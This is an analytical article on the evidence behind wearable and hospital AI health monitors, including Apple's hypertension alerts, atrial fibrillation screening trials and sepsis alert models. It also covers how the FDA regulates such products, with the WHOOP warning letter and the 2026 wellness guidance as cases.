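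Until then, the ratio of 1.11 for skin tone, which Apple treats as no meaningful difference, applies only to people who stayed in the analysis. As an extreme case, suppose that missing watch data caused every exclusion, that exclusion was unrelated to blood pressure and that sensitivity was 41.2% in everyone who remained. The effective sensitivity among everyone enrolled would then be 28% for the darkest skin types and 36% for the others.

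The overall sensitivity is uncertain for the same reason. If 31.4% of the 366 had hypertension, they would add about 115 cases. Sensitivity among everyone enrolled would then be 34% if the watch notified none of those 115 people and 51% if it notified all of them. The lower figure is more relevant to people who wear the watch irregularly, because the feature sends no notification when it has too little data. A wearer may therefore receive no alert either because the model found no signs of hypertension or because it had too few segments to assess.

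### Repeated 30-day windows

The main study lasted one month, but the feature starts a new evaluation every 30 days, and each one can produce a false alert. If specificity is 92.3% and errors are independent, 62% of people without hypertension (0.923⁶) would receive no alert in six evaluations.

Far fewer people received false alerts than independent errors would predict. FDA's clearance summary describes a two-year study with six separate windows per person, in which 86.4% of 187 people without hypertension received no alert (confidence interval 80.2% to 92.5%), so chance does not explain the gap. Among the 121 with normal blood pressure, 92.5% received no alert, compared with the 75% expected if errors were independent. Most of the false alerts came in the first month.

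Errors must therefore tend to recur in the same people. Someone whose arteries produce a misleading pulse wave in January will probably still have one in March. This benefits most healthy wearers, who won't accumulate false alerts over time.

This is less good for people with hypertension, because the feature probably misses the same people repeatedly. If misses were independent, the chance of missing a person six times in a row would be 0.588⁶ = 4%, and the feature would notify 96% of hypertensive wearers within six windows. The pattern of false alerts gives no reason to expect a figure that high. The summary does not report sensitivity over the six windows, so it's unclear how many missed cases the later windows catch. But a second or third month without an alert adds less reassurance than the first.

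The PPV may also change with time. Over six windows, the share of healthy people with at least one false alert rose from about 8% to 13.6%. Sensitivity would have to rise from 41% to about 72% over the same period to keep the PPV constant.

### Whether a passive alert should meet the standard of a screening test

In a January 2026 editorial in the journal *Hypertension*, Cohen and five other researchers wrote that the feature's performance "is not suitable for large-scale, reliable hypertension screening" (quoted in Live in the Future). Screening usually calls for high sensitivity, and this feature misses 59% of cases.

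In its September 2025 validation paper, Apple had already distinguished the feature from a screening test because it works passively in the background of a consumer product. Live in the Future goes further, arguing that the watch can reach people who currently get no screening. Someone who would not have had a blood pressure check this year loses nothing if the watch misses their hypertension and may gain a great deal if the watch detects it. Apple's paper overstates the result by describing 41% as "nearly half", but the argument doesn't depend on that description.

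There is also a case for the high threshold. In an interview reproduced in longform.social's *How Apple built hypertension notifications for Apple Watch* (2026), Steve Waydo, Apple's director of health sensing, argues that frequent false alerts would undermine the feature because people would stop trusting it. Live in the Future proposes the opposite trade-off, with 70% sensitivity and 75% specificity. In the example of 1,000 people with 10% prevalence, that would catch 70 cases instead of 41, but false alerts would rise from 70 to 225 and the PPV would fall to 24%. A clinic that could check everyone with a cuff the same day might accept this. Apple's choice looks defensible for a consumer product that leaves the next step to the wearer.

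A single cuff check in a clinic can also miss nearly half of hypertension cases. Google Research's *Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors* announced a competing smartwatch system in November 2026, with results in *Nature*. Yesil (2026), in *Smartwatch AI Outperforms In-Clinic Hypertension Screening*, reports a trial in 196 people that compared the watch and an initial office check with ambulatory monitoring, in which a portable cuff takes readings throughout the day and night. The watch had a sensitivity of 65.8% and the office check 55.3%, both at a specificity of 90%. The watch therefore detected 50 of the 76 people with hypertension and the office check 42, a net difference of eight people. Google's system can't be ranked against Apple's on these figures because the trials used different participants and reference standards.

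The best objection to a passive alert is that missing a case may do harm. HealthDay's *Apple Watch May Not Identify All Individuals With Undiagnosed Hypertension* quotes the *JAMA* letter's warning that false reassurance "may discourage some individuals with undiagnosed hypertension from obtaining appropriate screening". A 62-year-old man who trusts his watch might skip the yearly check that would have found his hypertension, leaving him worse off than if he had never turned the feature on. The FDA's indications state that people who receive no notification may still have hypertension, and Apple reminds users of this at set-up, but they may not remember it a year later.

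The size of this harm depends on behavior. Of 1,000 wearers with undiagnosed hypertension, about 412 get an alert and 588 do not. Suppose half of the 412 go on to get a diagnosis that they would otherwise have missed, a gain of 206. The feature would then do more harm than good only if over 35% of the other 588 missed a diagnosis because they felt reassured, which seems unlikely. But if only a tenth of the people with an alert followed it up to a new diagnosis, the break-even point would drop to 7%, which is much easier to imagine. (This counts diagnoses only and ignores the cost and worry of false alerts.)

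Live in the Future points out that nobody has measured either rate. Apple cannot supply them from its own records because its privacy rules keep it from seeing how the feature performs on customers' watches. To measure them, researchers would have to recruit wearers who agree to share their notifications, give everyone a cuff measurement at the end, and compare their clinic visits with those of similar people without the feature.

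Doctors can advise their patients before that study is done. Bress recommends that a patient with an alert have a careful cuff measurement in the clinic, followed by home or ambulatory readings to confirm the diagnosis. A patient without an alert should keep to the ordinary screening schedule. In the United States, that means a check every three to five years for adults under 40 with no added risk factors, and every year from age 40.

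## Evidence that monitoring improves patients' health

A correct alert improves a patient's health only if someone sees it, a doctor confirms the condition with a more accurate test, the patient starts treatment, and the treatment prevents more harm than it causes.

Some patients are lost at each step between an alert and treatment, and these losses compound. Suppose 100 people with undiagnosed atrial fibrillation each get a correct alert. Eighty of them see a doctor, a follow-up test finds the condition in 40, and 32 of those 40 take an anticoagulant, a drug that makes blood clot less easily. If the drug prevents one stroke a year for every 100 people treated, those 32 people will have about one stroke fewer over three years. The drug may also cause bleeding in some of them.

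False alerts take up the same appointments as correct ones. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts* describes 3,820 people in Japan with hypertension who used a home ECG monitor for three months. Of these, 1,700 received at least one alert for possible atrial fibrillation, and doctors who read the traces confirmed it in 220 (13%). If all 1,700 had gone to a clinic, about seven in eight would have gone because of a false alert. Having a nurse read each trace before the patient makes an appointment could prevent many of those visits.

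### Screening for atrial fibrillation

The Apple Heart Study had no control group, so it could not show whether notifications prevented strokes. Its positive predictive value of 84% applies to notifications that came while the wearer also had an ECG patch on. Among notified participants who later returned a usable patch recording, only about 34% had atrial fibrillation on it. Osonuga, Dave and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Devices and Machine Learning in Cardiovascular Monitoring*, attribute the lower figure largely to intermittent episodes and the delay before the patch test. A recording without atrial fibrillation therefore did not prove that the notification had been wrong.

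Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch*, report EQUAL, a randomized trial that enrolled 437 Dutch patients aged 65 or over with an elevated risk of stroke and gave half of them a watch for six months. According to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*, these patients wore the watch for at least 12 hours a day and recorded a 30-second ECG when they had symptoms or the watch detected an irregular pulse. Two cardiac nurses reviewed the recordings within 24 hours and discussed suspicious ones with a cardiologist. The team phoned patients if it confirmed a problem.

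Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 21 of the 219 people with a watch (9.6%) and 5 of the 218 without one (2.3%), which is one extra diagnosis for every 14 people given a watch. Twelve of the 21 had no symptoms, while all five people diagnosed in the control group had symptoms. Everyone with a diagnosis started an anticoagulant.

EQUAL supplied the steps that are most likely to fail for someone who buys a watch in a shop. The review also caught many errors. Of 37 patients with at least one ECG initially labeled as atrial fibrillation, only 20 turned out to have it. The trial was too small to show any effect on health, with one stroke and one cardiovascular death in the watch group and two heart attacks in the control group. (Apple lent the watches, and a foundation paid for the study.)

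Larger trials, mostly of ECG patches or handheld recorders, have measured strokes as an outcome. In GUARD-AF, researchers assigned 11,905 Americans aged 70 or over to a single 14-day patch or to usual care. The American College of Cardiology's *GUARD-AF* (2024) reports no reduction in strokes or bleeding, but the trial stopped early because of the COVID-19 pandemic. AMALFI, the British patch trial, also found no clear effect on strokes.

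STROKESTOP, a Swedish trial, offered 75- and 76-year-olds two weeks of handheld ECG recordings. Its main outcome combined death, stroke, other clots and major bleeding, so it counted the harms of treatment as well as the benefits. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Clinical outcomes in systematic screening for atrial fibrillation* reports an estimated 4% reduction in this outcome, with a 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio of 0.92 to 1.00. *Recent-onset atrial fibrillation* describes most of the other trials as neutral, although analyses that pool them have found a small but significant reduction in strokes.

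### Why finding more episodes may not prevent strokes

Screening partly brings forward diagnoses that doctors would have made anyway. The AMALFI patches found atrial fibrillation in 4.2% of the people who wore them. Two and a half years later, 6.8% of the screened group had a recorded diagnosis, compared with 5.4% of the usual-care group, according to Awesome Capital's *Afib diagnoses up with patch monitors* (2025). The difference between the groups was only 1.4 percentage points.

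By a rough calculation, those 14 diagnoses could prevent about half a stroke over two and a half years. This assumes that each of the 14 people has a 2% yearly risk of stroke without treatment, that all of them take anticoagulants, and that the drugs cut the risk by two-thirds. If 25 of the 1,000 people would otherwise have had a stroke, screening would lower the total by about 2%. A trial would need more than three million people to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference, and AMALFI had about 5,000.

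The neutral trials do not establish whether treatment helps the people identified by screening, but they make a large short-term benefit for the whole screened population unlikely.

Longer monitoring also finds milder cases of atrial fibrillation. *Perioperative Arrhythmias* cites CRYSTAL-AF, a trial in people who had had an unexplained stroke, where implanted recorders detected atrial fibrillation in 12.4% of patients within a year, compared with 2.0% for conventional monitoring. The *2026 Asia Pacific Heart Rhythm Society (APHRS) Guidelines (Part I)* warn that more sensitive monitoring may produce more false positives and find more people who spend little time in atrial fibrillation. These people generally have a lower risk of stroke than patients whose atrial fibrillation shows up on a routine ECG, so they have less to gain from an anticoagulant, but their risk of bleeding on the drug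 is not correspondingly lower.

ARTESiA, a trial published in 2023, compared the anticoagulant apixaban with aspirin in 4,012 people whose pacemakers or other implants had recorded episodes of atrial fibrillation lasting from six minutes to 24 hours. Apixaban lowered the yearly rate of strokes and related clots from 1.24% to 0.78%, but raised the rate of major bleeding from 0.94% to 1.71%. For every 1,000 people treated for a year, there were about five fewer strokes or clots and eight more major bleeds. A stroke often does more lasting damage than a bleed, so the drug may still be worth taking, but the case for it is much less clear than for someone with a high stroke risk.

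Smartwatches may miss many of the shortest episodes of atrial fibrillation. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) reports results from a trial of two watches in patients with a recent stroke, in which sensitivity depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long patients wore the watch. Missing short episodes is a fault in a detector, but it may lead to few strokes and is less serious than missing long episodes because the watch was charging.

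Older people have more strokes, but they are also frailer and bleed more easily, which complicates the choice of whom to screen. The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) suggests that people aged 65 to 74 might benefit more from screening than the very old.

Two very large trials test this directly. *The Heartline Experience* describes an American study that randomly assigned people aged 65 or over to receive an Apple Watch or no watch, in a ratio of three to one. TCTMD reported that the study had more than 34,000 participants and that its results were due in March 2026. SAFER, in England, lends people a handheld ECG recorder. The NIHR Cambridge Biomedical Research Centre's *Cambridge-led study becomes largest randomised atrial fibrillation screening trial ever undertaken* (2025) reports that SAFER has over 89,000 participants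 at 197 practices, and the trial's researchers expect follow-up to end in 2027. A trial of that size can reliably detect a fall in strokes of roughly a tenth, so it could miss a benefit as small as the one calculated above.

### Alarms on a hospital ward

On a ward, a nurse with several other patients usually responds to alerts. If a model scores each of 30 patients once an hour and wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of those scores, it will produce about 50 false alarms a week. If one patient a week deteriorates and the model catches it, about one alarm in 51 is correct. At ten minutes each, the false alarms take up more than eight hours of nursing time a week.

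A specificity of 99% is hard to interpret unless the study states whether it counted patients or hourly scores, because false alarms on 1% of hourly scores are a much heavier load for staff than false alarms for 1% of patients. False alarms also cluster, because a patient with an unusual but harmless heart rate sets off the alarm repeatedly. A useful study reports the number of alarms per patient per day, how many patients they came from, and how often and how quickly staff responded.

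*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study of the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of American hospitals had installed. About 7% of the hospital stays studied involved sepsis. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

In May 2026, the FDA cleared a sepsis monitor from the New York company Bayesian Health. *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, a company press release published by Health IT Outcomes, calls it the first cleared product that continuously looks for sepsis before a clinician suspects it. The release cites a 2022 study in *Nature Medicine* of 764,707 patient encounters at five hospitals, including 17,538 encounters with sepsis. The software had a sensitivity of 82%,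 and doctors confirmed about one in three of the cases it flagged.

| Per 1,000 hospital encounters | Epic model, 2021 study | Bayesian Health, 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 23 |
| Of these, flagged | 23 | 19 |
| All patients flagged | 180 | 57 |
| Flagged without sepsis | 157 | 38 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 33% |

The studies used different hospitals and different definitions of sepsis, so their results are only roughly comparable. But sepsis was three times as common among the Epic model's patients, which should have favored that model because PPV normally rises with prevalence.

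Staff response matters as much as the number of alerts. According to the release, clinicians ignore other continuous sepsis tools because those tools alert constantly, often for patients whom staff have already identified. The release reports an 89% adoption rate and a 5.7-hour lead time for Bayesian Health's own software.

### Did the sepsis alerts save lives?

According to the release, patients with sepsis are 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians act on the alerts in time than when they do not. This figure does not compare hospitals with and without the software, and the timing of clinicians' responses was not randomized.

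Such a comparison can show a benefit where none exists. Suppose that 10% of patients with typical sepsis die, that 16% of those with unusual symptoms die, and that the speed of the response makes no difference. Suppose also that typical cases make up 75% of the prompt responses and only 35% of the late ones, because doctors recognize them sooner. Mortality would be 11.5% after a prompt response and 13.9% after a late one, a 17% reduction due entirely to the mix of patients. The researchers adjusted for how sick the patients were, but they could adjust only for differences that the records capture. Suchi Saria, who founded the company, was one of the researchers.

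Prompt treatment of sepsis very probably saves lives, so some of the 18% may well be real. The study is good evidence that staff at five hospitals used the alerts, but weaker evidence of how many deaths the software would prevent at another hospital.

SCREEN, a randomized trial that Yaseen Arabi and colleagues published in *JAMA*, tested a much simpler sepsis alert that used only breathing rate, systolic pressure and alertness. The electronic alerts were switched on in random order across 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals, with about 60,000 patients. The risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts on, with a margin of error from 7% to 23%. Every ward started without alerts and ended with them, so the analysis had to separate their effect from other changes over time, including the COVID-19 pandemic, which began partway through. Randomizing the order still gives a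 fairer comparison than comparing prompt with late responses. The trial also suggests that a crude alert can help if staff have a clear routine for answering it.

Evidence of health benefits is harder to find for wearable patches on wards. The Feinstein Institutes reported how early their chest-patch model gave warnings, but this doesn't show whether patients' health improved. To measure the benefit, a hospital would have to compare patients whose nurses see the forecasts with patients whose nurses don't. It should assign whole wards to one group, because a nurse who answers alerts for one patient may start watching the others more closely.

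### Monitoring at home

Home monitoring has more support for heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly. Tudor, Tupu and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care*, associate structured programs with 18% to 32% fewer hospital admissions for heart failure. They add that the effect of combining several readings to predict a decline comes partly from how care is organized. These programs normally include staff who review the readings, call the patient and adjust medicines, so a comparison with usual care can't separate the effect of the sensors from that of the staff. A third group that received the calls without the sensors would show how much each contributes.

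The mAFA-II trial tested care after a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation by assigning groups of patients, 3,324 people in all, to either a care program run through a smartphone app or usual care. *Perioperative Arrhythmias* reports that the combined rate of stroke, other clots, death and readmission to hospital was 61% lower with the app. The reduction came largely from fewer readmissions, so the trial does not show that the app prevented strokes. Readmission also depends partly on the choices of doctors and patients, who may be more willing to wait if they know the patient is being monitored at home. Avoiding a hospital stay could still be a real benefit, since it saves money and trouble.

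### Three of 1,357 authorized devices

Abulibdeh and colleagues tried to count how many AI devices on the American market have outcome evidence. They took every AI device that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025, 1,357 in all, and looked for studies in three ways:

1. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for each device's name and maker together with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission".
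2. They extracted trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages for devices cleared through the 510(k) route.
3. They searched for papers that cited those registration numbers.

Only 34 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, 12 had posted results, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Three (0.2%) had been evaluated on patient-centered outcomes, which the researchers defined by a trial's primary endpoint. These outcomes included death, stroke, hospital admission, quality of life and the ability to work, but not sensitivity, specificity or readings such as blood pressure.

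The paper's own table lists four of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective. Radiology software accounts for most of the devices (1,059) but only three of the trials. Among the other 298 devices, 31 (about 10%) had a trial, and the share for cardiovascular devices was 9.5%. A device also counts as "evaluated" even if its trial found no benefit.

The method probably misses some studies. A trial that begins after clearance is unlikely to appear in the device's FDA summary, so only the PubMed search could find it. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look systematically for unregistered studies, could not access some FDA summaries and had no comparison with devices that don't use AI. The true number is therefore probably higher than three, but the share would reach 1% only if the search had missed more than ten such devices.

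Most of the 34 trials found were small, with 25 enrolling no more than about 500 people. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and 28 had accuracy or another indirect measure as their main endpoint.

### Reporting guidelines

Abulibdeh and colleagues want journals and funders to enforce reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper should disclose. Four of these guidelines cover the successive types of study that an AI monitor goes through.

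| Guideline | Type of study | Example | What the paper should disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Developing or testing a prediction model | A model that forecasts deterioration | Data sources, inputs, missing data, performance at each test |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | A watch alert checked against an ECG | Who took part, the reference test, unclear or missing results |
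| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use with real patients and staff | A sepsis alert on its first ward | How staff used it, errors, safety problems, effect on workflow |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomized trial | Wards with and without the alert | Software version, handling of poor input data, what staff did with the output |

SPIRIT-AI, a companion to CONSORT-AI, covers the trial's protocol, the plan researchers write before they start. Comparing the protocol with the trial report can reveal whether the researchers changed the main outcome after seeing the data.

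The guidelines specify what a paper should report, but they don't ensure that the study is good. A paper on a study of 16 healthy students could report every item on the STARD-AI list. Still, full reporting would have answered several questions that published results for monitors leave open, such as why participants with dark skin were missing from an analysis.

### Whether outcome trials should come first

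Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that no device is ready until someone has shown that it benefits patients. They propose a test on varied existing data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 people with patient-centered outcomes after clearance. Even under this plan, a product could be sold before the outcome trial ends.

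A trial of 2,000 people would often be too small. If 2.5% of the control group has a stroke, a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the device prevents nearly two-thirds of strokes. In patients with sepsis, if 15% of the control group dies, the same trial could detect a smaller benefit, a fall in deaths of just over a quarter. Bigger trials take years, and the maker may have replaced the software by the end, a problem the paper also mentions.

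The opposing view is that a monitor's accuracy is enough evidence when doctors already know that the follow-up care works. *Apple to Oranges*, an EBSCO commentary on EQUAL, argues that early detection is not overdiagnosis when earlier treatment meaningfully reduces risk. Manufacturers aren't expected to run a stroke trial for each new model of blood pressure cuff, because decades of trials have shown that lowering high blood pressure prevents strokes.

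This argument depends on whether the device finds patients like those in the treatment trials. It works fairly well for hypertension alerts. A cuff confirms the diagnosis, and the treatment trials enrolled people diagnosed that way, so the main unknown is whether wearers follow up the alert. The argument is weaker for atrial fibrillation screening, because the standard anticoagulant trials mostly enrolled people whose atrial fibrillation appeared on an ordinary ECG, while continuous monitoring also finds people who spend much less time in atrial fibrillation.

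The argument is weakest for hospital alerts. A sepsis alert changes what staff do for every patient on the ward. Some patients receive antibiotics they don't need, and others wait longer while a nurse checks a false alarm. Accuracy figures don't measure these effects. Outcome trials also cost less in hospitals, because a hospital group that already plans to install an alert can switch it on ward by ward in random order, as the SCREEN hospitals did, and count deaths from its routine records.

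## United States: wellness product, clearance or approval

Few monitors need an outcome trial before they can be sold in the United States, and some need no government review. The evidence the FDA asks for depends on what the maker says the product is for, how much harm it could do and whether a similar device is already on the market.

### From intended use to a route to market

The decision runs in this order:

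1. The FDA establishes the intended use. The maker's own description is the main evidence, but the agency can also look at the product's design and at how the company distributes it.
2. It decides whether the product is a device. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Since 2016, the law has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease.
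3. It places the device in a risk class. Makers of class I devices, which carry the lowest risk, follow general rules on matters such as registration and labeling. Class II adds special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. Class III is for the highest risks.
4. The class, and whether a similar device exists, determine the route to market.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show |
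|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device, the predicate, is already legally on sale | The same intended use as the predicate, and no technical differences that raise different questions of safety or effectiveness |
| De Novo request | The device is of a new type, with low to moderate risk | General controls, or general and special controls together, are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective |
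| Premarket approval (PMA) | The device is in class III | Reasonable assurance that this particular device is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials |

Wearable medical devices generally take the 510(k) route, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FDA Continues to Ease Regulatory Hurdles for Wearable Health Products*. A 510(k) submission can rely on bench tests alone, but the FDA can ask for a clinical study if those tests are not enough.

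A new type of device falls into class III by default, even if it poses little risk. The De Novo route lets its maker ask for a lower class. *De Novo Requests for Diagnostic Devices*, a guide by the consultancy Innolitics, notes that the FDA typically wants more testing for a De Novo request than for a 510(k). Competitors benefit from that testing because they can use the new device as their predicate. The FDA is still creating new device categories for machine learning. In June 2026, it issued an order putting one type of software in class II (FDA, 2026). This software takes measurements from medical images and comes with a plan for later changes.

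### Special controls for heart notification software

Special controls can include performance standards, testing, patient registries and surveillance after sale, according to the federal definition that Lexaris reproduces. The rule that covers Apple's hypertension feature began with Viz HCM, Viz.ai software that checks 12-lead ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Viz.ai filed a De Novo request in January 2023, and the FDA responded by creating a device type called cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software.

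Under FDA's definition, this type of software checks noninvasive signals for a single cardiovascular condition and suggests that the patient may need further tests. It does not provide a diagnosis, and it does not detect irregular heart rhythms, so a watch's atrial fibrillation alert falls under a different rule.

The special controls for this type require clinical testing to measure how often the software misses the condition or flags healthy people, and software testing to find faults in the code. They also require testing with users to check whether people understand the result, and a label that discloses the software's performance and limits.

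Later products that fit the definition don't have to repeat the De Novo process. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380* lists seven product codes under the rule, for conditions including coronary artery disease, a weakly pumping heart and high pressure in the arteries of the lungs.

### Apple's feature and its predicate

In February 2025, Apple submitted a 510(k) for its hypertension feature, naming Viz HCM as the predicate. The two products appear to have little in common.

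| | Viz HCM | Apple's hypertension feature |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | Hypertension |
| Signal | 12-lead ECG, analyzed on request | PPG, collected over 30 days |
| User | Clinician, by prescription | Watch owner, without a prescription |
| Sensitivity | 68.4% | 41.2% |
| Specificity | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Reported PPV | 13.7%, at a prevalence of 0.2% | 70.9%, at a prevalence of 31.4% |

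FDA states in its clearance letter that the feature is substantially equivalent to its predicate but doesn't explain why. Apple argues in its 510(k) summary that the intended use is the same because each product checks non-invasive signals for a single cardiovascular condition and suggests follow-up without making a diagnosis. It also argues that the differences in disease, signal and user raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness, and that tests under the special controls can address those differences.

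Apple's feature looks far more reliable in the last row of the table only because hypertension is much more common than HCM. At a prevalence of 31.4%, Viz HCM's sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 97%. At 0.2%, Apple's would give a PPV of about 1%. A Viz HCM alert multiplies the odds of disease by about 76, compared with 5.35 for an Apple alert, so a finding of substantial equivalence does not mean that two devices are equally accurate.

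One objection to Apple's comparison with Viz HCM is that it describes the intended use so broadly that almost any heart alert would share it. The difference in users also matters more than the summary suggests, because a cardiologist who receives a Viz HCM result can look at the ECG and disagree with the software, while a watch owner sees only the notification. The FDA's definition of the device type also refers to signals used "as part of routine medical care", which describes a hospital ECG well but applies only awkwardly to pulse waves that a watch collects at home. Apple's comparison does not discuss the phrase.

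Wider criticism of the 510(k) process is much older. In 2011, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded that comparing a new device with an earlier one generally does not establish that the new one is safe and effective. The committee recommended replacing the process.

In Apple's case, the comparison mainly determined which rule applied. The evidence came from a study of 2,229 people with performance goals set in advance, and a De Novo request would probably have needed much the same study. The criticism applies more strongly to later products. The day after clearance, the FDA gave the feature its own product code, for hypertension software, and a competitor can now name it as a predicate. If the FDA accepted each new product with a sensitivity up to 3 percentage points below that of its predicate, sensitivity could fall from 41% to 26%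 after five products. A fixed minimum sensitivity in the special controls would prevent this.

### The warning letter to WHOOP

WHOOP, a Boston company, sells a screenless fitness band by subscription. Its Blood Pressure Insights feature estimates systolic and diastolic pressure each morning. According to WHOOP, the user takes one cuff reading at set-up, and the software then bases its estimates on heart rate, the variation between heartbeats and blood-flow patterns during sleep. The company trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members. That averages about three nights per person, which is not much data for learning how one person's pressure changes.

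WHOOP met with the FDA twice in May 2025 and argued that the feature was not a medical device. The agency disagreed in its *Warning Letter* (2025), dated July 14, which said that the company was selling an unauthorized device and could face seizure of its products, a court injunction or fines.

The FDA mainly argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with the diagnosis of high or low blood pressure, whatever the maker says about it. The agency had long treated ordinary blood pressure monitors as devices even when their labels did not mention hypertension. It also noted that WHOOP's app displayed the estimate on a green, yellow and orange gauge, and that WHOOP promised "medical-grade" insights on its website. The FDA did not think disclaimers outweighed this design and advertising, and cited evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

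The letter's second argument was that a falsely low estimate is risky because it may reassure someone with hypertension. If a doctor then finds high pressure in the clinic, doctor and patient may both attribute it to nerves and delay treatment. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so the wearer has no easy way to notice the error.

WHOOP replied that the feature showed members how blood pressure relates to sleep, stress and exercise, and compared it to the breathing-rate trackers that wearables already offer without clearance. The company added in *We Stand by Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature* that members see disclaimers at set-up and in the app, and that they should have access to data about their own bodies. It also said that the FDA had not questioned the feature's accuracy. That is true of the letter, which describes what a wrong reading could do but presents no evidence that WHOOP's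 readings were wrong. WHOOP said in its statement that it had validated the results against clinical readings, but gave no error figures.

Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August that Whoop would not disable its blood pressure feature. Some lawyers also thought the FDA had gone too far. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, called the agency's approach aggressive, and Orrick's *Will FDA’s Warning Letter to WHOOP Put a Chill on Wearables?* (2025) noted that the approach seemed to conflict with the administration's campaign for wearables. The health secretary had told Congress in June 2025 that he wanted every American to wear one within four years.

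The FDA's argument about risk was stronger than its argument that the measurement is "inherently associated" with disease, because the risk argument depends on what happens when this particular measurement is wrong. A fast or irregular pulse is also associated with disease, yet the agency lets fitness watches display heart rate.

### The January 2026 wellness guidance

Six months later, the FDA changed its policy. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on January 6, allows some products that estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose to count as wellness products if they meet six conditions:

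- The product does not pierce the skin and is not an implant.
- It involves no technology, such as a laser, that could harm people without specific controls.
- Its maker does not intend it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease.
- It is not a substitute for a device that the FDA has authorized.
- It does not prompt or guide specific medical action.
- It does not show values that mimic clinical ones unless someone has validated them, for example through the manufacturer's own tests or published research.

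One of the guidance's examples closely resembles WHOOP's feature. The example is a wrist-worn product that assesses activity and recovery and reports sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure, the last two from a PPG sensor. The FDA considers it a low-risk wellness product if the blood pressure values are validated and no claim implies medical use.

A product loses its wellness status if its advertising, screens or functions refer to a disease or a diagnostic threshold, or claim medical-grade accuracy. A wellness product may suggest that seeing a health professional could be helpful when a value falls outside a range "appropriate for general wellness use", but the message may not name a condition, call the value abnormal or mention a clinical threshold. For example, a band could display a blood pressure of 138/88 and suggest seeing a doctor, but it could not describe the reading as high.

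Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, write that the new text "guts" the warning letter, which they had already thought was weak. They also find the guidance confusing because a maker may show validated clinical values but not clinical thresholds, so it apparently has to invent a separate "wellness" range. They add that telling people to seek advice without telling them why will confuse them.

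The guidance also keeps part of the FDA's earlier argument about risk. It still recommends considering whether the agency actively regulates products of the same type, a test the FDA used against WHOOP in 2025. The FDA regulates blood pressure monitors, and the guidance lists them as an example of products outside the wellness policy. The wrist-worn example is consistent with this only if the maker's claims, rather than the measurement, determine the product's type.

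Lawyers disagree about how large the change is. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) observes that all the revisions concern sensor-based products, particularly wearables. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* argues that they are not a wholesale revision of existing policy. The conditions on invasive products remain, for example. *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that glucose wearables with tiny needles now qualify if people with diabetes are told not to use them, but the guidance excludes these wearables because the needles enter the skin. The change is large for blood pressure, though, because the FDA had threatened legal action over a product nearly identical to one it now gives as an acceptable example.

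### What has reached the market

The dispute ended on June 17, 2026. In FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026), the agency told WHOOP that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature, in view of the new guidance and the changes WHOOP had made to the product and its labeling. The letter does not list those changes, and it applies only to the modified version. Reuter (2026), in *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature*, reported the decision a week later. By late August the feature was on sale in WHOOP's most expensive membership, at $359 a year, according to Washenko (2026), in *Why would you pay $359 for the most expensive Whoop membership?*

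The closeout letter means that the FDA decided not to apply its rules. The letter is not a clearance, and the FDA made no finding that the estimates are accurate. According to the guidance, a product's inclusion under the wellness policy does not establish that it is safe or effective.

At least three products on the American market use an optical sensor on the wrist to give people information about their blood pressure: WHOOP's feature, Apple's feature, and Hilo, a cuffless monitor from the Swiss company Aktiia. Orrick reports that the FDA cleared Hilo in July 2025 for sale without a prescription.

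| | WHOOP Blood Pressure Insights | Hilo | Apple's hypertension feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the wearer sees | A daily blood pressure estimate | Blood pressure measurements | A notification of possible hypertension |
| Intended use | Wellness | Measuring blood pressure | Prompting a medical check |
| FDA status | Wellness policy, no clearance | 510(k) clearance | 510(k) clearance |
| Evidence of accuracy | The maker's validation, by a method it chooses | A comparison with reference readings, which the FDA reviews | A clinical study of the alerts, which the FDA reviews |

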